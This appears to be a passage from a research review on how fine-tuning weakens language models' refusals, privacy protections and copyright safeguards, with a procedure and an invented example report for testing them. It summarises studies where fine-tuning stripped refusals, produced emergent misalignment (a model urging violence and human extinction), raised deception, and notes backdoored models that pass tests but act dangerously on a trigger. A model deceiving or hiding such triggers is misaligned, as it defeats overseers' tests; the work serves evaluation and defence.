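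The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models, on 3,000 examples from each of several public datasets. They tested privacy with PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios. Training on conversations about emotional situations lowered the two models' scores by 24.3% and 20.4%, and training on customer support exchanges lowered them by 17.1% and 18.9%. Training on GSM8K maths problems had almost no effect (1.7%). Training on programs rewritten to print their internal variables lowered the scores by 20.2% and 18.8%, although the programs contain no personal information.

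The researchers also ran AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for AI agents, on the models trained on dialogue, and scores changed by at most 2%. General knowledge held steady or improved. A company that checked only safety and general ability would have seen nothing wrong. Goel and colleagues compare the AgentHarm result with privacy drops of 19% to 20%, but only GPT-4.1-mini's results match those figures, so the comparison may rest on a single model.

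The stable safety score doesn't prove that the two safeguards are independent. GPT-4.1-mini's privacy score fell by 20.4%, from 95.5% to about 76%, which is a drop of 1.9 in log-odds. The same drop in log-odds would take a safeguard that works 99.8% of the time down to 98.7%, a change too small to notice on most tests.

In a separate experiment meant to isolate the cause, researchers generated 3,000 office requests, each with two responses that did the job equally well. The "helpful" response used whatever information the assistant could reach, and the "control" response asked permission first. The researchers trained six models on each version.

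| Model | Privacy score before | After helpful data | After control data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

Goel and colleagues report an average drop of 70.2% with the helpful data and under 1.5% with the control data. The control figure is inconsistent with their own table, in which three of the six control models lost 14% to 17%. The contrast is still very large, but the prompt that generated the helpful data asked for a "boundary-crossing response" and a description of the privacy norm it violated. The experiment therefore shows damage spreading within one safeguard, from mild privacy violations in office work to other private settings. The dialogue datasets are better evidence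 about ordinary fine-tuning.

The way Goel and colleagues used PrivacyLens also has a weakness. The model can answer only yes or no when asked whether sharing the information is acceptable, so a model that had simply become more inclined to say yes would score badly. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.6%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it must have said yes almost every time. Testing the models on scenarios in which sharing is acceptable would show whether they could still tell the difference.

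A habit of saying yes can't explain everything, because the models trained on helpful data also did 15% worse on average on a test that had them write messages. For example, in a message to a team leader about a change of project, GPT-4.1 mentioned the user's licensing trouble. However, Goel and colleagues don't report this test for the models trained on dialogue, the ones whose safety scores held.

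The researchers measured how strongly each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured the private answer over the leaky one. In the original model, only the late layers clearly favoured the private answer. After training on the helpful data, most layers favoured neither answer clearly, and the final layers favoured the leaky one. A direction separating private from leaky answers changed sharply from about layer 25 and had largely reversed by the last layer, with a cosine of −0.75 to the original. The equivalent direction for common-sense questions barely changed. This suggests that privacy is more fragile than common sense, but the researchers didn't compare privacy with refusals in this way, so the result can't show that those two fail separately.

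### Narrow training with wide effects

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence of spread. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad medical or financial advice, with rewards for cheating, and with examples that each look harmless on their own.

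Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how far the effect reaches. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out any test question on the subject of the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, they report

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

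which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models. The weapons column covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Flattery | Weapons | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 | 0.176 | −6.3 points |
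| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 | 0.080 | −4.1 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.024 | +3.8 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.000 | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 points |

The damage spreads, but very unevenly. Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive and otherwise hardly changed. Deception was already common before training, at 46% to 70%, so a shift of 0.425 from a starting rate of 60% is an increase of 17 percentage points. Refusal rates moved so little that a tester who counted only refusals would have missed most of the change.

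A short general test can also miss the damage. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions most researchers use, but it raised discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers for 12 of the datasets, and those models barely changed. In these experiments, the bad answers caused the spread, and fine-tuning on the subject alone did not. A company with clean data therefore has less reason to expect emergent misalignment. The researchers ran each combination only once, and LoRA reaches only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may explain why the damage did not spread in that model. None of the eight behaviours involves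 private data or memorised text.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. Some think training strengthens a bad persona the model had already learned. Others emphasise the intention that the data seem to imply, or features of the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation is based on a different mix of models and data, which makes the explanations hard to compare.

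There is more agreement that the spread follows some pattern. According to Domingues and colleagues, earlier work found that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice produces models that give harmful recommendations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow training from its internal states beforehand. They also found that the training shifted those states in overlapping directions for training and test questions. Damage may therefore spread between kinds of content that the model had already learned to represent as similar.

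If the bad-character account is right, a model that has taken on a rule-breaking character might also stop withholding copyrighted text. If the spread depends more on how similar the kinds of content are, training a model on bad medical advice may not change how it responds to a request for a chapter of a novel. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

### Refusals and copyrighted text in the same model

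Two studies come close to the missing test because both used *HarmBench* (2024), a public set of harmful requests that includes a copyright category. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to stop refusing requests. The model's compliance across six categories of harm rose from 0–23% to 86–97%, but its copyright score fell from 27% to 17%. In the larger 70B model, the copyright score went from 33% to 32%.

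Removing refusals released no additional copyrighted text. Scoring explains part of the difference between copyright and the other categories. A copyright answer counts only if it matches the real text, while an answer in the other categories counts if the model tries to help, even badly. The original model already produced matching text for 27 of the 100 copyright requests, and it may never have stored the rest in a form that those requests could reach. If so, refusals were blocking little copyrighted text. The drop from 27% to 17% could mean that training damaged the model's memory, though with 100 requests it could also be chance.

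Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, came closest to building the grid. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on six datasets and tested each version on five categories, including copyright, with requests that an automated method had altered to get past refusals. Their percentages correspond to 80 requests, which gives these counts of successes:

| Training data | Copyright (of 21) | Cybercrime (of 16) | Manipulation (of 17) | Crime (of 14) | Drugs and chemicals (of 12) |
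|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Electrical engineering | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal questions | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful answers, first set | 4 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Harmful answers, second set | 4 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 5 |

The second set of harmful answers added eight successes on cybercrime and twelve on manipulation, but only two on copyright. Legal questions added the most successes on copyright and none on cybercrime. These differences are weak evidence that the safeguards fail separately, because the copyright changes amount to only one to three requests. When the researchers altered the requests by a different method, the engineering data lowered the number of copyright successes from three to one.

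The copyright results also have problems that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Pandey and colleagues scored outputs with a classifier and don't mention comparing them with the original works, so invented lyrics might count as a success. They also didn't check which of the requested works the model had memorised. The harm results are more solid and agree with other evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals much more in some categories than in others. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), for example, compliance rose markedly for adult content and political campaigning but not for physical harm.

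### Better recall without fewer refusals

Private information can also be stored in a model's weights, and protecting it is then more like protecting the text of a novel. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested models' recall of 200 email addresses from the public archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They chose addresses that nobody could work out from the person's name. They then trained three models on 1,052 trivia questions, none of which involved an email address, and rewarded correct answers.

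| Model | Addresses recalled before (of 200) | After | Refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled more than twice as many addresses while refusing exactly as often. The researchers also asked about 100 invented people with invented addresses. The models never produced any of the invented addresses, so they were not just guessing more freely. The reported gains are slightly inflated because the researchers measured each model's recall at its peak during training.

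Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *Sleeping Secrets*. They applied the same weight changes to two matched models, only one of which had previously seen the private details. Recovery of those details rose from 42% to 63% in that model but did not rise in the other, so the gain depended on stored information.

The trivia experiment suggests that a model's recall can improve without the model becoming less willing to refuse. But Zhang and Mireshghallah counted refusals only when asking for email addresses. They did not test dangerous requests, so the trivia training might have weakened the models' refusals of those.

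### Why recitation needs more than a lost refusal

A refusal can fail through one changed decision, because the model already knows enough to answer and, as Cao and colleagues found, can still distinguish harmful requests. Recitation also needs stored text and a prompt that leads to it. Let a be the probability that the model attempts to comply and q the probability that it then gets every token of the passage right. Roughly,

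$$P(\text{answers the bank question})\approx a,\qquad P(\text{recites the passage})\approx a\,q$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises a from 0.02 to 0.65 for both requests and leaves q unchanged. The effect on a 50-token passage depends on how well the model memorised it.

| Request | Success before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| How to rob a bank | 1 in 50 | about 2 in 3 |
| Passage with 97% probability per token | 1 in 230 | 1 in 7 |
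| Passage with 80% probability per token | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 110,000 |
| Passage the model never stored | practically never | practically never |

Restraint falls by the same amount in every row, but a tester would see a disastrous answer to the bank question, a serious leak of the well-memorised passage, and no effect in the last two rows.

Fine-tuning can also change q. The trivia training probably did so for email addresses, and training on Murakami may have done so for other authors' novels. The effect may also cross languages. Liu and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-405B, fine-tuned only on English text by Murakami, also reproduced more of two French novels, although this result relies on their disputed coverage measure. Training that harms a model's memory would lower q, which might explain why Volkov's smaller model produced less copyrighted text after losing its refusals.

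By this reasoning, damage should spread unequally between the two safeguards. Weakening refusals should lead a model to reproduce a book only if it memorised the book well and refusals were preventing it from reproducing the text. Improving the model's recall of books need not affect its refusals at all.

However, the two probabilities may not be independent. A general return towards pretrained behaviour would raise both, weakening the two safeguards together. The rise in *a* may also not be equal for both requests, since Joad and colleagues found that some kinds of refusal survive when others are disabled.

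### The grid so far

The table below separates experimental findings from inferences. "Private details in the prompt" means the kind of privacy Goel and colleagues tested, which requires no memorisation.

| Training data | Harmful requests | Private details in the prompt | Memorised private data | Memorised books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Shown: refusals often weaken | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown: the only test was too small |
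| Maths problems | Shown: usually little change, with exceptions | Shown: almost no change | Unknown | Unknown |
| Emotional or customer support dialogue | Shown: little change on one test | Shown: protection weakens | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ordinary code | Shown: refusals often weaken | Shown: protection weakens if the code prints its variables | Unknown | Unknown |
| Trivia, with rewards | Unknown | Unknown | Shown: recall rises | Inferred: recall may rise |
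| Novels | Inferred: refusals may weaken | Unknown | Unknown | Shown: long passages come back |
| Insecure code or bad advice | Shown: more dangerous answers in most models | Shown: some models violate privacy | Unknown | Unknown |
| Harmful answers | Shown: refusals collapse | Unknown | Unknown | Shown: no rise in two models, on a mixed copyright test |

The inference about novels is based on the form of the data. Like Alpaca's examples, Liu and colleagues' training examples pair an open-ended request with a full reply and contain no refusals. The inference about trivia is weaker, because an email address is far shorter than a page of prose, and a small improvement in recall might not be enough for a model to recite a page.

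Most rows combine results from different models and training methods, so comparing columns within a row can mislead. Apart from Pandey and colleagues' small test, only the rows for dialogue and for harmful answers compare two columns within the same fine-tuned models. In both, one safeguard failed while the measure of the other stayed flat or fell. Each comparison has a serious flaw, since models may have scored well on the privacy test by habitually saying no, and there may have been little safeguard left for the copyright test to measure.

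The last column also doesn't show differences between kinds of text. The evidence on news comes from the deliberate attack on ChatGPT, which extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles, as Cooper notes. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) examines code models before and after fine-tuning, but much of it is about leaks of the new training data, which is a different problem. Nobody seems to have compared books, news, lyrics and code in one fine-tuned model.

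Two of the missing experiments would be fairly cheap to run. Liu and colleagues' training on Murakami's novels works on DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download. Sending the trained model a few hundred harmful requests would show whether training on novels weakens refusals. To test the opposite direction, researchers could fine-tune the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B on Alpaca and then ask it for chapters of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, since the base model can recite nearly the whole book.

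## How to test whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning

A company can fill in a small version of the grid for its own model. The procedure is simple, but minor choices can hide a failed safeguard.

### Writing down the claim

The claim that safeguards survive fine-tuning is too broad to test, because nobody can try every dataset and setting. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to rating a safe. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

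A claim about fine-tuning should likewise specify the safeguard, the types of content, who does the fine-tuning and on what data. It should also give the number of examples, the training method, the range of settings and a limit on acceptable damage, which the tester should set before seeing any results. For example, a company might claim that if a customer fine-tunes its model with LoRA on up to 5,000 harmless examples, at the learning rates it offers, harmful compliance will rise by no more than five percentage points. This claim does not cover reproducing novels, or customers who want to break the safeguard.

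A safeguard can hold up against a short fine-tuning attack and fail against a stronger one, so reporting only the first result would be accurate but badly misleading. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Booster, a defence that developers apply before releasing a model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After a short attack using mostly harmless data, Booster lowered the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 however they set up the defence.

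### Choosing the training runs

The training sets should differ in the ways that mattered in earlier experiments, so they should include general instructions, support conversations and novels. They should also include maths problems, which Goel and colleagues used as a control. If training on maths also does serious damage, the training settings are a more likely cause than the subject matter. A company that has permission to use its customers' data should include samples of it, because that data may not resemble any public dataset.

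Each dataset needs several runs, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices vary randomly between runs. Heimann and Jacob also drew a new sample of maths problems for each random seed, so their results reflected variation in the data as well. For each seed, they used the same sample for every training method they compared, so that no method had a more favourable sample than another.

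Qi, Wei and colleagues found that a single test run can be misleading. They re-examined RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal states for harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but they had always presented the examples in the same order. Qi, Wei and colleagues used the same code and settings but shuffled the examples and ran each test five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as the original Llama 2. Switching to widely used training software broke the defence more consistently.

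Fine-tuning on harmless data may be less sensitive to such details, but a tester shouldn't assume so. The runs should include the highest learning rate and the longest training that the claim covers, since both can increase the damage.

### Testing the original model and every copy

A tester has to test the original model as well as the fine-tuned copies to tell whether fine-tuning caused a failure. The requests, system prompt, filters and sampling settings should be the same for all of them. The template, meaning the wording around each request, also affects the results. The Llama model complied with 46.4% of requests in one template and 1% in another. A tester should therefore try at least the template used in training and the one customers will use.

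The first evaluation of TAR, a defence meant to keep a model from relearning hazardous biology, was misleading because of how the questions were formatted. An early version scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about the subject, the score expected from guessing. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. The developers released a second version that fixed this problem, but it often gave nonsensical replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

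Testers should try every copy on every type of content, whatever its training data. In the second version of TAR, work on one safeguard weakened another, and the model complied with 18.8% of the harmful requests in the collection from the 2023 experiments, up from 4.3% before the defence. Even tests of the same safeguard can give different results. In *TamperBench*, changes in the main harmfulness score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with changes on three other sets of harmful requests.

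The tests also need a measure of general ability, because a model that can no longer write sensibly may seem safe. A model can also lose its refusals along with so much ability that it may be of little practical use to a criminal. When Hossain, Kowal and colleagues searched for the training settings that produced the most harmful answers, some versions of Qwen3-8B scored as harmful although their accuracy on a broad knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%. The researchers therefore counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score.

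### Deciding whether an answer is a refusal

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot", but fine-tuning often changes how a model refuses. After training on Alpaca, the Llama model that Cao and colleagues tested generated a reply that growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home "is not recommended". A search for stock phrases would count this as compliance. Heimann and Jacob found that pattern matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, and by different amounts in different models. Pattern matching can therefore make safeguards seem weaker when only the wording of refusals has changed.

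A second language model can judge the answers by their meaning. Heimann and Jacob used a judge from a different model family than the model they tested. Cao and colleagues used two judges and four labels: refusal, compliance, incoherent text, and deflection, which covers lectures and safe alternatives. The judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after LoRA training, but in only 93.3% after full training, the method that weakened refusals most.

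Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, so people need to label a sample. The sample should include answers from the fine-tuned copies, whose style may confuse a judge that does well on the original model. If the judge correctly identifies a share s of compliant answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the true rate p follows from the measured rate m:

$$p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

If the judge catches 95% of compliant answers (s) and wrongly flags 3% of refusals (f), a measured compliance rate of 12% means a true rate of about 9.8%. A model that never complied would still score 3%. For safeguards that rarely fail, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real failures, so someone should read every flagged answer.

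The test should also include harmless requests, and privacy scenarios where sharing the information is appropriate, to show whether a copy has become more likely to comply with requests in general. Cao and colleagues suggest reporting a frozen probe's result alongside the refusal rate.

### Deciding whether a text is a recitation

With open weights, a tester can choose passages that the base model has clearly memorised. With a closed model, the tester can at least include well-known public-domain passages that the original model recites freely. If a fine-tuned copy can no longer recite those public-domain passages, its failure to recite novels doesn't show that the copyright safeguard still works.

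Under Cooper's standard, a match counts only if it is at least 50 tokens long and the prompt did not supply the words being tested. Several kinds of prompt are worth trying, such as a direct request, the opening of the passage and a summary, because a model may reproduce the passage in response to one but not another. When the model does not reproduce it, the tester should record whether the model refused or wrote a new scene.

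One attempt per prompt can easily miss a leak. If a model recites a passage in 1% of attempts, a single attempt will probably miss it, while 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. A report should give the number of attempts and their cost, because a passage that appears once in ten attempts matters more to an ordinary user than one that takes thousands. With open weights, the tester can calculate the probability directly, which can show that a passage has become 50 times as likely even if no attempt has produced it.

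The test also needs a negative control that uses the same fine-tuning, prompts and matching rules, but with books published after the model's training ended. If a developer claims to have removed a book from the model, a relearning test is needed as well.

### How many requests and how many runs

Suppose a fine-tuned model complies with 12% of 288 harmful requests, the number that Cao and colleagues used. The 95% margin of error is

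$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{288}}\approx 0.038$$

or about four percentage points. This covers only the luck of which requests the tester chose. It doesn't cover the luck of the training run, which can matter much more. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, seeds alone moved harmful compliance by as much as 26 points. In four of the 40 pairings of model and dataset trained with LoRA, some seeds counted as weakening refusals and others did not.

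Testing with more requests doesn't reduce the variation between fine-tuning runs. Suppose three runs with different random seeds give rates of 7%, 10% and 19%. Their average is 12%, but the usual 95% interval for the average over all possible seeds extends about 15 points either way, so it runs from zero to 27%. Five runs with the same spread would reduce the margin to about eight points. For a fixed amount of computing, a tester will often learn more from extra runs than from thousands of extra requests.

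Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If one run in ten breaks the safeguard, there is a 59% chance that five runs will miss the problem. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Results of zero need similar care. If a model recites nothing in response to n independent prompts, the highest recitation rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

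If a model recites nothing in 300 test prompts, its true recitation rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a service that handles 10,000 such requests a month would produce about 100 recitations. To support an upper limit of 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts with no recitations.

Those prompts also have to be independent. Three hundred attempts at one passage provide information about that passage alone. Ten passages from each of 30 books are better, but a model that has memorised one page of a book is more likely to have memorised another. If results within a book have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 prompts are worth only about

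$$\frac{300}{1+(10-1)\times 0.3}\approx 81$$

independent ones, and the plausible rate rises to nearly 4%. One passage from each of 300 books would be a stronger test of the same size.

A difference that isn't statistically significant is also weak evidence that a safeguard survived. If compliance rises from three requests in 100 to seven, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about ten, so the test can't rule out serious damage. The upper end of the interval must be below five points to support a claim that the damage is smaller than that.

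The report should give the worst run beside the average, because each customer receives a single fine-tuned model. Picking the worst of many runs exaggerates the damage slightly. If 40 runs, each tested on 288 requests, all had a true rate of 12% and independent measurement errors, the highest measured rate would typically be about 16%. To correct for this, the report should also give the result of retesting the worst run's model on new requests.

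### When someone is trying to break the safeguard

Testing a safeguard by fine-tuning on harmless data can't show that it would withstand a deliberate attack. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, two of which were harmless fine-tuning. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that met their requirement for general ability. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

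Some of these models had extra defences. One, called CRL, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious fine-tuning the average was 0.85 with or without it. CRL might therefore be worth having for ordinary customers, even though it offers almost no protection against an attacker. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 but greatly reduced general ability. The main experiments covered models of up to eight billion parameters, but two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to break in small trials.

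One review found a wide gap between developers' tests of their own defences and tests by outsiders. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but the best defence in outside tests lasted several hundred. Qi, Wei and colleagues found the same problem with TAR, whose developers had reported that two attacks recovered none of the lost biology knowledge. When they ran each attack five times, the most successful run reached more than 60% accuracy, close to the original model's score.

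Attacks on the weights can also reveal knowledge that prompting doesn't recover. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried 11 attacks on models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Unlearning had reduced one model's accuracy from 70% to 26%. The best prompt-based attack raised it only to 28%, but the best attack on the model's weights or internal states raised it to 66%. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

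Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning attacks tended to succeed more often than prompt attacks on the same models, and that the two success rates were correlated. Fine-tuning could therefore give a cautious estimate of how well a model would resist prompt attacks that haven't been invented yet. Harmless fine-tuning was a poor stand-in for harmful fine-tuning, because its pattern of success across models was closer to that of some prompt attacks.

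### What developers and providers check

Developers of open-weight models have good reason to run such attacks before release, because they can't withdraw the weights afterwards. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers had comprehensively tested their models with the safeguards removed. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

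*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing its gpt-oss models, fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This kind of test estimates the harm a determined attacker could do, but it doesn't show what happens when a publisher fine-tunes the same model on short stories.

Providers that fine-tune models for customers can check the training data, the finished model and its later use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes all three checks as current practice and cites OpenAI and Microsoft for tests of the finished model. It also warns that an attacker can train a model to behave well in tests and become dangerous only when its input contains a secret trigger. Passing an ordinary test is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is safe if the customer is well-meaning than if the customer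 is an attacker.

According to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, its Azure service scans the training data, rejects the job if it finds too much harmful content, and names the categories involved. After training, it tests the model's answers before the customer can deploy the model. The table compares the categories in that test with those in two other Microsoft safeguards or tests.

| What Microsoft checks | Violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm | Copyrighted text | Private information |
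|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before deployment | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Default filters during use | Yes | Yes, as "protected material" | Not listed |
| Public safety rankings of models | Partly, through broader categories of harm | Yes, as a separate ranking | Not listed |

The filters are part of Microsoft's default safety policies, which customers can reconfigure. They may block a recitation, but they don't test whether the model has become more likely to produce one. Microsoft does test for copyright when it ranks models, using HarmBench and reporting the copyright results separately from other harms, but the documented check on fine-tuned models did not include a copyright test. A model could pass that check even if it had become much more likely to recite novels or disclose customers' bank balances.

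OpenAI also tests fine-tuned models for safety, but a model that passes may fail if it is retrained later. In a forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that one model had passed but a new one trained on the same data with the same seed and settings had failed. The reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, but didn't explain what went wrong. The case is a reason to record the date of every provider's test.

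### An example report

A company that offers fine-tuning of an open-weight chat model might want to tell customers that the model's safeguards hold. Before testing, it would write down the conditions its claim covers, such as fine-tuning with LoRA on up to 5,000 harmless examples at either of the two learning rates it offers. It would also write down the limits it expects to hold under those conditions. For example, no customer's fine-tuning will raise harmful compliance or privacy failures by more than five points, or make the model recite more than 1% of memorised passages.

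The company fine-tunes 40 copies, using four datasets, two learning rates and five seeds for each combination. With all filters off, it tests them on 288 harmful requests, 300 privacy scenarios and 300 memorised passages, each from a different copyrighted book. It makes ten attempts at each passage and counts a success if any output contains a match of at least 50 tokens. People check a sample of the judge's decisions and every apparent recitation. The table gives invented averages over the ten runs for each dataset, with the worst run in brackets.

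| Training data | Harmful requests answered | Private details wrongly shared | Memorised passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 5.0% | 0% |
| General instructions | 14.6% (24.0%) | 7.1% (9.7%) | 0% (0%) |
| Maths problems | 2.4% (4.5%) | 5.2% (6.3%) | 0% (0%) |
| Customer support | 3.5% (6.6%) | 16.4% (21.0%) | 0.1% (0.3%) |
| Public-domain novels | 5.9% (9.0%) | 6.0% (8.3%) | 1.2% (2.7%) |

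None of the fine-tuned copies reproduces any of 300 passages from books published after the model's training. The original model reproduces 64% of a set of famous public-domain passages, and the copies reproduce between 60% and 67%. General knowledge scores barely change.

The company also retests two of the worst copies on new material. The one trained on general instructions answers 21.2% of 288 new harmful requests, compared with 2.4% for the original model. The one trained on novels recites seven of 300 new passages, while the original recites none.

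These results contradict the claim. Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals by far more than five points, and fine-tuning on customer support data did the same to privacy safeguards. If the company had averaged harmful compliance over all 40 copies, it would have reported a rise from 2.1% to 6.6%, which is within its limit but does not describe any actual customer.

The recitation results also don't show that the copies stay within the 1% limit. The worst copy trained on novels recited seven times in 300, which suggests a rate of about 2.3%. One of the customer support copies recited only once, but its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.6%. The company would need to test more passages to show that the customer support copies stay within the limit.

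The company can conclude that fine-tuning on general instructions badly weakened refusals but didn't cause the model to recite copyrighted passages in this test. The results on public-domain passages make it unlikely that the model had just forgotten the copyrighted ones. The copyright safeguard may still have been damaged, because the copyrighted passages could have become more probable without appearing in ten attempts. Since the model has open weights, the company could check this by calculating the probabilities of those passages before and after training.

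The maths results do not establish that maths data are safe. None of the ten runs exceeded the limits, but if those runs are typical, up to about a quarter of future runs could. The company did not include song lyrics, news articles or code, so these would need their own tests, as would a different base model. The filters were off, so the recitations show what the model can produce, but a customer using the service might see an error message instead.

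The company could tell customers, "In our tests, fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals, fine-tuning on customer support data weakened privacy protections, and fine-tuning on novels led some copies of the model to reproduce copyrighted passages. Test your own model for all three problems before you use it."
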